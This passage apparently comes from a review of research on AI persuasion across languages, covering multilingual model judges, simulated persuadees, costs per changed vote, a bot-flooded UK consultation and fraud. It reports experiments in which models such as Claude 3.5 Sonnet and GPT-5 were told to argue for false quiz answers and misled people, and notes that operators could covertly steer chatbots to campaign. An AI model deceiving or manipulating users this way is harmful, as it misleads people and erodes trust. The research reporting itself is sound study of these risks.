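These beliefs had no clear relation to who had written the text. About 57% of readers suspected AI when no model had been involved, and 54% did when one had. The women may have given less because they disliked the idea of AI in charity work. Or, as with the Czech poems, they may have suspected AI because the text had not moved them. Biswas and colleagues did not assign the beliefs at random, so they cannot separate these explanations. They also caution that they did not measure specific cultural differences between the groups.

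Language most clearly affected how much the writers used the assistant. Those who had started in Spanish later used it to generate English text 10 times in total, compared with 28 times for those who had started in English, although both groups had the same English assistant. With 16 writers in each group, the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a model's poor performance in one language can discourage people from using it in another. A bilingual campaign team might then use models less in English than the models' performance in English would justify.

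### Comparing languages rather than countries

None of these experiments randomly assigned readers or chat partners to a language. Biswas and colleagues varied the order of languages for writers, but showed readers advertisements only in the readers' native language. In the election study, Canada and Poland differed in candidates and party system as well as language.

The Polish results show that chatbots can persuade people in a language other than English and outside English-speaking countries, but not that they would do as well in every language. Models have a fair amount of Polish text to learn from and write the language well enough to discuss national politics at length. A model that makes obvious mistakes in Nepali or Zulu might persuade far fewer people, or it might do nearly as well if readers can follow its arguments.

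Canada would be a good place to randomly assign bilingual people to one of their languages, because many people there speak both English and French and vote in the same national elections. A similar experiment could be run in India with English and Hindi, and it would be more informative about languages that appear less in models' training data.

Such a test would need many participants. The main Canadian comparison involved 766 people and had a margin of error of about 3.2 points for each candidate. Based on that margin, detecting a two-point difference between languages with a 95% interval would take roughly 4,000 people in each language. Researchers have already run much larger experiments in Britain, but bilingual participants are harder to find, so researchers may be tempted to simulate them with models.

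## Can automated tests replace people in other languages?

A persuasion experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people for each language, so researchers who compare many languages mostly use models instead. Some use a model judge to rate texts, such as for emotional appeal. Others use a simulated persuadee, a model that plays the listener in a conversation and reports whether the listener's view has changed.

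An automated judge may misread a text, for example by missing that a Japanese sentence is rude. Researchers can check for this by having native speakers label the same texts. A judge can also read a text correctly but be wrong about its effect on people. To check for that, researchers need texts whose effect they already know.

Models can learn to predict persuasion to some extent. However, the model that picked replies in the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had learned from people's conversations in English, so a Finnish version would probably need similar conversations in Finnish.

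### Can a model tell which arguments change minds?

Most judges have no such training. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight ordinary models on posts from ChangeMyView, an English-language Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. The models played the post's author, read each reply separately and said whether it had changed their view.

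The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the real authors, so a panel of model judges would probably share mistakes. For example, replies that brought in something new persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

The wording of the task also made a big difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite counted about 80% of the replies as persuasive when it played the author, but only about 20% when it predicted the author's reaction as an observer. (Both figures follow from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.) The share of simulated people who change their minds therefore means little on its own.

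These results may be a bit unfair to the models, because nobody measured how well a human reader could predict a stranger's change of mind. A model judge might also be bad at predicting individual reactions but good at telling which of two chatbots is more persuasive on average. But those comparisons can be wrong too. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot that used far more manipulative techniques, by a model judge's count, was barely more effective.

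### Judging text in other languages

A reliable automated judge should give the same verdict on the same content in any language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested this with five models from 2024 or earlier and parallel texts in 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

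The verdicts were more consistent across languages than the low kappas suggest. The models judged only correct reference answers, so most verdicts should have been "correct", and kappa can be low in such cases even if the verdicts rarely differ. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 but accepted 97.7% of the answers, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54, on a set of summaries where its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time.

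Many researchers don't check an automated judge in each language separately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes evaluations that rely on a judge's results in English or report a single figure for all languages. In one, the judge's grades correlated at 0.95 with experts' grades across two languages combined. A combined figure can be high even if the judge agrees less with experts in one of the languages.

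*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two openly available models in ten languages, using prompts meant to elicit help with crimes, privacy violations and other harms. A model judge and human annotators labelled each response as acceptable or not.

The automated judge's labels differed from the human annotators' by more than 5% in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The gap was smaller in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. They disagreed most often because a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. For example, one response explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair and added some legal cautions. The judge accepted it, but the human annotator did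 not.

The amount of training text does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Each institute labelled its own languages, often with only a few annotators, so some may have been stricter than others. The exercise tested safety responses, so it bears only indirectly on persuasion. It shows that researchers can't assume a judge works equally well in every language, even for a yes-or-no question.

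### Persuasive wording in 16 languages

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest multilingual study of persuasive writing. In it, GPT-5-mini wrote short messages in 16 languages, including Finnish, Japanese, Khmer and Uzbek. Each writing task had two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender, such as asking a female or a male coworker to swap lunch shifts.

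GPT-4o then compared the two messages in 19 categories, including logical and emotional appeals, appeals to authority, scarcity ("only today"), warmth, directness and politeness. It scored each category from −3 to 3, depending on which message had more of it. It rated every pair twice, once in each order, because judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first.

Messages to women were generally warmer and more polite, and messages to men more direct and practical, a pattern that largely held across the languages. When Pauli and colleagues compared some of the languages, GPT-4o rated the Japanese and German messages as more formal and polite than the English ones, while the English ones scored higher in most other categories.

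The researchers checked whether the judge worked outside English by having Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the messages into English and GPT-4o rate them again. The pattern across the 19 categories hardly changed, with correlations from 0.90 for Khmer to 0.99 for Italian. The total difference between messages to women and men changed by less than 15% in 13 of the 15 languages, but by 20% in Slovak and 52% in Vietnamese.

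This suggests that GPT-4o reads most of these languages about as well as it reads English translations of them. It does not show that native speakers would agree with the ratings, because human annotators checked only English texts. Translation can also remove important features of the original. An English version of a Japanese message may lose its level of politeness, and a good translator may turn clumsy Khmer into smooth English. The check also covered only the comparison between messages to women and messages to men, not the comparison between languages.

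Pauli and colleagues measure persuasive language, which they define as a style meant to influence someone, whether or not it succeeds. They leave open which style works best. The higher scores for English therefore don't mean that the English messages would persuade more people. Japanese readers might well find a polite message more convincing than one full of emotional appeals. The categories also come mostly from Western theories of persuasion, as the researchers acknowledge, and may not cover what works elsewhere.

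### Ranking languages by "symbolic power"

A simulated persuadee does give an outcome, because it accepts or rejects a request. *Measuring the Symbolic Power of Languages with LLM-based Multilingual Persuasion Simulation* (Huang and Cheng, 2026) used such outcomes to compare the symbolic power of languages, which is the prestige and authority a language gives a message regardless of its content. For example, people in Morocco may take a speaker more seriously in French than in Moroccan Arabic.

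GPT-4o played both the persuader and the persuadee in 130 everyday situations, ten in each of 13 areas such as finance, health and art. The prompts told both sides which country they were from and which language to use. After each round, the persuadee accepted or rejected the proposal, and the conversation ended after five rounds at most. The index works as follows:

1. A conversation scores 1 divided by the number of rounds before the persuadee accepts, or 0 if it never does. Acceptance in the second round therefore scores 0.5.
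2. The scores for each language are averaged within each area.
3. The index is a language's average minus the average of all the country's languages, divided by the standard deviation between those languages.

| Place | Languages | Main result | Mismatch with research on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | English, Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil | English led in most areas | Tamil and Telugu scored too low |
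| Morocco | French, Standard Arabic, Moroccan Arabic | French led in business, education and technology | little |
| Malaysia | English, Malay, Chinese, Tamil | English led in business, Malay in areas tied to national identity | Chinese and Tamil scored too low |
| Hong Kong | English, Chinese in simplified characters, Cantonese | different languages led in different areas | simplified characters did well in politics and literature |
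| Finland | English, Swedish, Finnish | English led in many areas | Finnish and Swedish scored too low |

The index shows the order of languages but not how much they differ. If the average scores for English, Swedish and Finnish are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the index is about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. It is the same if the scores are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. With only ten situations per area, small differences could easily be due to chance, and the index makes them look as large as real ones.

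It is also doubtful that the simulation measures audiences at all. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about the prestige of French in Morocco and English in India, so it could reproduce these patterns without showing how Moroccans or Indians respond to a message. It may also produce better arguments in English, or be easier to persuade in English, which would raise the English scores for reasons unrelated to prestige. Huang and Cheng see the results as evidence that models have learned links between languages and authority, which is reasonable but concerns the model rather than human audiences. The Finnish result is a reason for caution in using the index to predict whether Finns would find a chatbot more convincing in English.

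Giving simulated people more detailed backgrounds can make conversations richer without solving this problem. *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated speakers from eight countries, some of them in their native languages. In one version, another model checked each statement and had it rewritten if it conflicted with typical views in the speaker's country. But real people often hold views that are unusual in their country, and those who do may be the easiest or hardest to persuade. Human annotators rated the quality of the dialogues, but nobody tested whether real people from those countries would respond the same way.

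### Simulated and real persuadees

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated targets of persuasion with real people. English speakers in the United States talked with GPT-5 and, after each of its messages, rated how much they agreed with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid. About half barely changed their ratings. Most of the others changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back.

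The researchers built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of related beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos harm attention becomes more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims, the network updates its beliefs, and the model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. The researchers compared this setup with a plain model and with one that was given the related beliefs but did not have to update them by rule.

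| Persuadee | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Prediction error (0 to 1) | Extra effect of mere repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 | not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 | −0.069 |
| Plain model | 64.7 | 0.145 | +0.076 |
| Model told about related beliefs | 64.2 | 0.145 | +0.098 |

The high human-likeness scores come from a model judge. The prediction error is a more direct comparison, based on 76 people who discussed one claim. It measures how far a simulation's beliefs were from those of a real person who had started from similar beliefs. The three simulations had nearly the same error, slightly lower than the error from using another person as the prediction. This isn't surprising, because a simulation that gives typical answers will usually be closer to a random person than another random person is.

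The last column shows the clearest difference. It compares the effect of GPT-5's arguments with that of a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the plain model more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain model's belief rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition alone, while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect.

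This also changed which persuader seemed best. Among six persuaders, including several leading models, simple repetition ranked second when the persuadee was the plain model, first when it was the model told about related beliefs, and last when it was the Bayesian network. Moore and colleagues did not test repetition on people, but it probably wouldn't persuade them better than leading models do. If plain models serve as the persuadees in a comparison of languages, the results could therefore mostly reflect how easily the model gives in when it reads Hindi or Finnish.

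Simulated listeners can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated participants than with real people, probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

### The case for automation and the case for trials

The best argument for automated tests is that most languages would otherwise have none. Pauli and colleagues paid little more than a dollar for GPT-4o to compare 150 pairs of messages in both orders. A researcher can run the same test in Khmer and Uzbek the day a new model comes out, without recruiting anyone. Repeating the same prompts also makes it easier to see what has changed between models.

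*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated persuasion as a scalable alternative to human annotation, which is slow and expensive. In its simulations, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both did better than Claude 3 Haiku. The paper reports that its results agree with human assessments from earlier studies. This agreement is encouraging for comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that simulations can compare persuasiveness across languages.

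The UK AI Security Institute uses both automated tests and trials with people. Gausen lists five kinds of test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, simulated conversations, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring of real use, and randomised trials with people. Automated tests are useful for spotting persuasive arguments in a model's replies and are easy to run regularly. But influence also depends on the setting and on how long people use a system, so the institute still prefers to measure it with trials.

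An automated judge that reads single conversations would be unlikely to discover what the institute found in one of its own trials. Over a month, 3,500 people talked with chatbots that sought a personal relationship to different degrees. People came to want more of the chatbots' company even as they enjoyed it less.

### What can be known without a human trial

Take Khmer, and suppose that nobody has run a persuasion experiment in it. The table shows what researchers could still learn.

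| Method | What it can show about Khmer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Whether a model agrees to write a scam or false propaganda in Khmer | Whether anyone would believe it |
| Model judge, checked by Khmer speakers | Whether the model's Khmer arguments contain as many claims, or as much flattery, as its English ones | Whether these features persuade Khmer readers |
| Simulated persuadee | How the model's behaviour changes with the language, and which differences are worth testing on people | How many people would change their minds |
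| Ratings by Khmer speakers | Whether the writing is clear, natural and polite | Whether it changes attitudes or actions |

A refusal test may be the most useful of these for a developer, because a model that readily writes scams in Khmer is a problem even if nobody knows how well the scams work. Even a small persuasion trial would also add a lot. The American debate experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. If Khmer speakers' answers varied as much, a trial with 200 people in each of two groups would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points. It could distinguish a 10-point effect from none, but could not show that a model is two points less persuasive in Khmer than in English.

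## Can fluent models deceive people at scale?

Most persuasion experiments can't show whether a model has deceived anyone, because they ask about matters of opinion, such as whether Britain should raise a tax, which have no correct answer. With quiz questions, researchers can count how often a model talks someone out of a correct answer and into a false belief. Deceiving a whole population is harder, because a model can only mislead the people it reaches.

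### Talking people out of the right answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who was paid for persuading them. The study randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

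| Partner | Correct answers | Difference from working alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |

People misled by Claude answered about 55% of questions correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without the deception, they would have answered about 70% correctly, so it lowered their score by about 15 percentage points.

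Claude's truthful arguments were more persuasive than its false ones, measured by the share of answers they could change: the truthful arguments removed about 41% of the wrong answers, while the false ones removed about 22% of the right ones. The table seems to show that Claude was better at deceiving people than at informing them because people who are right 70% of the time have more room to get worse than to improve.

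A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a similar result. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8% when the model argued for wrong answers and rose to 83.6% when it argued for right ones. This experiment had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues point out that neither model's safety measures stopped it from misleading people who lost money as a result.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more absolute words, such as "completely", which were associated with success but may not have caused it. The later British experiments with debaters found no sign that confident wording explained AI's lead.

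Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question, mostly because people became less willing to accept its false answers. After quiz takers had once confidently kept the right answer against Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. In the same situation, quiz takers followed human persuaders' advice almost as often as before. People seem to trust an AI less after they notice its errors.

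### An assistant that is always wrong

People may not notice many of a fluent model's errors without help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an advisor. The first four discussions gave the advisor a track record. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

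The third experiment was the hardest for the advisor, GPT-4.5. Each of the 420 students ended with the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the right answer after every discussion, and others did not. For comparison, some students received only a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong answer at the end.

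| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad advisor. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time persuaded about as many students as one that had been right every time. The difference between 48% and 38% could be chance, since each group had only about 40 to 60 students. Conversations also persuaded students much more often than hints that merely named an answer, so the model's arguments evidently made it more persuasive.

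The advisor's record mattered even less when students were unsure of their original answer. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they accepted the always-wrong advisor's final answer 89% of the time and the always-right advisor's 90% of the time. These students had so little confidence that about 40% might have switched by chance.

Jones and colleagues found that trust in an advisor mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to trust it more once it proved reliable. Even students who learned that the advisor was nearly always wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because someone who thinks an advisor is just bad at physics may go on trusting it about money.

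The two studies seem to disagree about whether people can become suspicious on their own. But the decline in the quiz was slow, about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers. Over four questions that adds up to about six points, which a study with groups of 40 to 60 students could easily miss.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using 386 English speakers in the United States. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported what the person already thought. The last conversation, in which the advisor always disagreed, gives a better idea of how well each could deceive:

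| Advisor in the last conversation | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

The human advisors were much worse at defending falsehoods than truths. GPT-5's success fell less, although the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so a practised con artist would be a tougher comparison. Some of the participants made up facts even when arguing for the right answer, including one who said Mount Everest was less than a mile tall.

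GPT-5 did not need to pass as a person to mislead the people who talked to it, 94% of whom correctly judged that it was an AI.

Newer models may also defend falsehoods more persistently. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a falsehood, it conceded that the other answer was right in 4.6% of conversations, counting only questions that the fourth experiment also used. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

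People who know a subject are somewhat harder to mislead. Across the four experiments, a model had about an 82% chance of talking someone out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, but a 60% chance if they were 90% sure. A model that argues in Finnish about Finnish law may therefore be less likely to persuade people who deal with that law every day, however good its Finnish is.

Both studies used English. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in Hebrew in which models were about as persuasive as people on controversial topics, but those topics have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether models deceived anyone. The quiz would be quite easy to translate into Hindi or Japanese, and people's wrong answers would show whether models deceive as well in those languages as in English.

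### From one conversation to a population

A conversation that misleads one person in seven does not mean an operator could mislead a seventh of a country. Four things have to happen before a model changes a population's beliefs. The operator has to reach people, they have to pay attention, the model has to persuade them, and the effect has to last until it matters, or the operator has to repeat the conversation.

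People drop out at each step, and the losses compound. This table illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers for an election in a country with 4 million adults.

| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Half of all adults see an advertisement for the chatbot | 2,000,000 |
| Attention | 1 in 100 of them starts a conversation | 20,000 |
| Persuasion | The conversation changes 1 vote in 10 | 2,000 |
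| Lasting effect | 1 in 3 of these changes survives until election day | about 670 |

A ten-point effect among people who talk to the chatbot becomes a change of less than 0.02 points across the population, or about one adult in 6,000. A more persuasive model could not change this much, because even if every conversation succeeded, the total would be about 6,700 votes. If half of the people who saw the advertisement talked to the chatbot, the total would be about 33,000 votes, even if the model were no more persuasive.

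This is the main reason Felix Simon and Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the British experiments, emphasise attention. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* makes the same argument about misinformation, which has no effect if nobody sees it. People's time is limited however many posts a model writes, and political content competes for it with entertainment and other political content.

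*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. It argues that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to bring about. If that is right, people who already follow politics closely will see the most machine-written propaganda, and many of them have made up their minds. Simon adds that the same bottlenecks limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking or give up harmful conspiracy theories.

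The multiplication leaves out some things that could raise the total. An operator can target undecided voters in a close district, where a few hundred votes might decide the result. People can also pass on what a chatbot told them.

### What a changed vote costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, replaced some of these assumptions with measurements. They first ran two experiments, each with more than 5,000 Americans. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants changed opinions about as much as a three-minute video by a teacher. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

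The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that at first offered no reward and later offered $1 for a conversation. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

| How people were reached | Cost per conversation | Cost per changed vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
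| Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube, no chatbot | – | $100 |

The cost per vote depends on the effect after a month. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting change, one change takes 20 conversations, which at $3.68 each cost about $74. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published article's range as $48 to $75.

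Chatbots look cheaper than video advertisements here, but the comparison depends on two assumptions that favour chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in the survey would remain in real life, where people look away or do something else. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, in their calculation. They also assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect outside the survey. With the median answer, changing a vote with video would cost about $7 rather than $100, far less than with a chatbot.

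They acknowledge both assumptions, and also say that people who came from Meta's advertisements engaged less with the chatbot than people from Prolific. The chatbot estimates are therefore probably too low. The data show more convincingly that few people want to talk to the chatbot. In the campaign with the $1 reward, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages.

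If the same share of 130 million American adults responded, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes. That is 0.04% of the people reached, even though each conversation had an effect of five points. The response rate might have been lower if a political campaign, rather than a university, had placed the ads. Prolific was the cheapest option but had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to change about 5,500 votes.

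Each conversation in the first Meta campaign cost $3.68, of which about five cents went on using the model. Nearly all the money was spent on getting people to start talking, so even a free model would hardly reduce the total. A propagandist who moves from English to Polish or Hindi has the same problem, because a model will translate the campaign for little money but the propagandist still has to find an audience in each new language.

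### When people start the conversation themselves

These calculations assume that someone has to buy people's attention. This is becoming less true because people already go to chatbots for advice, so those chatbots don't need advertisements to reach them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, mostly for information or practical guidance.

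Suppose that half of the 4 million adults in the invented country regularly use the same chatbot, and that it changes the vote of one user in 200 (also an invented figure). That would be 10,000 votes, about 15 times as many as the advertising campaign won, even though the campaign had a much stronger effect per conversation. A small influence on everyone who uses a popular service could therefore matter more than a strong influence on the few who answer an advertisement.

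The company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions or training to make it campaign for a candidate among its users, and a government with power over the company might force it to. An outsider can't simply tell ChatGPT to do this. The low cost of everyday chatbot use should therefore increase concern about developers and governments much more than concern about an ordinary propagandist with a subscription.

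The effect of a single political conversation mostly fades within months, but a chatbot that someone asks for advice every day has many chances to renew it. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, and warn that the risk will grow as more people use them. They also note that long relationships with users would be expensive for a campaign that had to pay for them.

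But repeated contact also gives people more chances to catch a chatbot lying. The experiments with feedback suggest that this can protect people quite well when they learn the truth quickly. Someone who asks for directions soon finds out whether the answer was right, but may never find out whether a chatbot was right about which party caused a recession. Political deception could therefore remain effective for longer than lies about everyday facts, especially if the chatbot is accurate about everything else. Among the students who received feedback, the advisor that had always been right before misled them the most.

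### 90,835 responses that persuaded nobody

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore found that the health department had classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Nearly all of them opposed the restrictions.

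News reports, such as Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026), attributed this to AI. But the study does not identify the technology that produced the responses, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out. The responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered only three questions. A simple program could have sent them without a language model, so the case is evidence about volume rather than fluent writing.

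Suspected bots submitted enough responses to reverse the apparent result. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have seemed to oppose the restrictions. It excluded the suspected bot responses from its analysis and found that 79.6% supported the restrictions, which went ahead.

This could work without changing anyone's mind because it targeted the government's impression of public opinion. Most of the steps in the invented election therefore don't apply. The sender didn't need an audience or a persuasive argument, only a form that accepted the responses and officials who would count them. Text that nobody reads can still have an effect if an institution treats the number of responses as a measure of public support.

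Mass responses also predate today's language models. Maani and Gilmore mention an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns. Those campaigns may well have involved real people, but an organiser doesn't need AI to outnumber everyone else.

The health department identified the suspected bots partly because their data did not fit the route a person would take through the form. Many of their responses were also duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Better prose alone would not have hidden these signs. The department has not published its full method, and it released too little data for Maani and Gilmore to check the classification. They also could not establish who sent the responses or why, although the scale and near-uniform opposition suggested a coordinated campaign.

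Deception would be harder to detect in a consultation that relies on written comments. Japanese readers could hardly tell a person's comment on government policy from those written by models, and officials who read hundreds of individually worded comments might not realise that they came from one source. Bot Mutiny quotes Maani's warning that "what we can't catch, we don't know about." The campaigns that are discovered are probably the clumsier ones, so they may lead people to underestimate the rest.

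Governments can check a consultation against other evidence. The UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* cites a YouGov poll for the charity Action on Smoking and Health, in which 74% of adults in Great Britain supported restricting the promotion of vapes where they are sold. The poll asked a slightly different question, but a consultation in which 81% appeared to oppose restrictions would at least have looked odd beside it. Governments can also read consultations for their arguments and information instead of counting votes, so that a thousand copies of an argument carry no more weight than one.

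Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. An official looking for machine-written text might suspect someone who writes in a second language or asks a chatbot to help with the wording. If officials begin to doubt every comment, genuine respondents lose influence even when no bot has sent anything.

This is closer to the harm that worries Simon in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions.

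### Why fraud is different

Losing most people at each step is much less of a problem for a fraudster than for a political campaign. In another invented example, a fraudster sends a million messages and one person in 1,000 answers. Of those 1,000, one in 50 loses €2,000. The fraudster makes €40,000 by deceiving only 20 people, or 0.002% of those contacted, while 20 votes would be useless to almost any campaign.

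Fluency can determine whether a fraud is profitable. If a scheme would earn €40,000 with fluent messages, clumsy ones that put off three quarters of the potential victims would reduce that to €10,000, and the fraudster may also have to pay staff to hold a thousand conversations. A model can write in the victim's language and hold all the conversations at once, so it may make fraud profitable even if it would never change an election result.

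This matters most for languages that few outsiders speak. A foreign criminal group used to need someone who knew Finnish to deceive its speakers in writing, and finding that person might not have been worth the cost for a market of only around five million people. The Japanese market is far larger, but the language is also hard for most foreigners to write convincingly. In both cases, poor translation could have protected people by making messages from abroad easy to recognise.

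The Finnish Turing test suggests that people should no longer rely on stiff or faulty Finnish to expose foreign fraudsters, since judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were usually wrong. Someone who receives a fraudulent message could make the same mistake, and may even trust the message more because it sounds local. The judges knew that one of the two writers was a machine, but the recipient of a fraudulent message gets no such warning.

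To obtain money, a fraudster needs more than a model that can pass as a person in a game. The fraud also requires a believable reason for contact, a way to receive the payment, and a victim whose bank or family does not intervene. Fluent Finnish helps with only the first of these. Telephone fraud may be harder still, because the spoken systems tested in English and Chinese passed as human much less often than models do in text. Clumsy wording may also keep protecting people for a while in languages that models still write badly.

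In the studies where the model gave wrong advice, people trusted it a lot at first and withdrew that trust when they learned the right answer. This suggests another reason to worry about fraud, because victims often get that feedback only after the money has gone. Banks could provide it earlier by checking unusual payments with the customer, which would work the same way whether the scam message was in English, Finnish or Japanese.

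Official fraud figures could help show whether the language barrier has fallen, but a rise in reported losses in Finland or Japan wouldn't be enough evidence, because it might come from more online payments, better reporting or more active criminals at home. Researchers could learn more by comparing fraud that depends on written conversation with fraud that doesn't, such as the use of stolen card numbers. If conversation-based fraud grew faster, and grew most in the languages where models had improved most, translation would be a likely cause.

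Researchers could also ask native speakers to rate how natural the Finnish is in fraudulent messages from different years, without telling them the dates. If the Finnish had become more natural but the proportion of recipients who lost money had stayed the same, better language would have made the messages more convincing to read but no more effective. If that proportion had risen as the Finnish improved, fluency might be part of the reason, although criminals could also have improved their stories over the same period.
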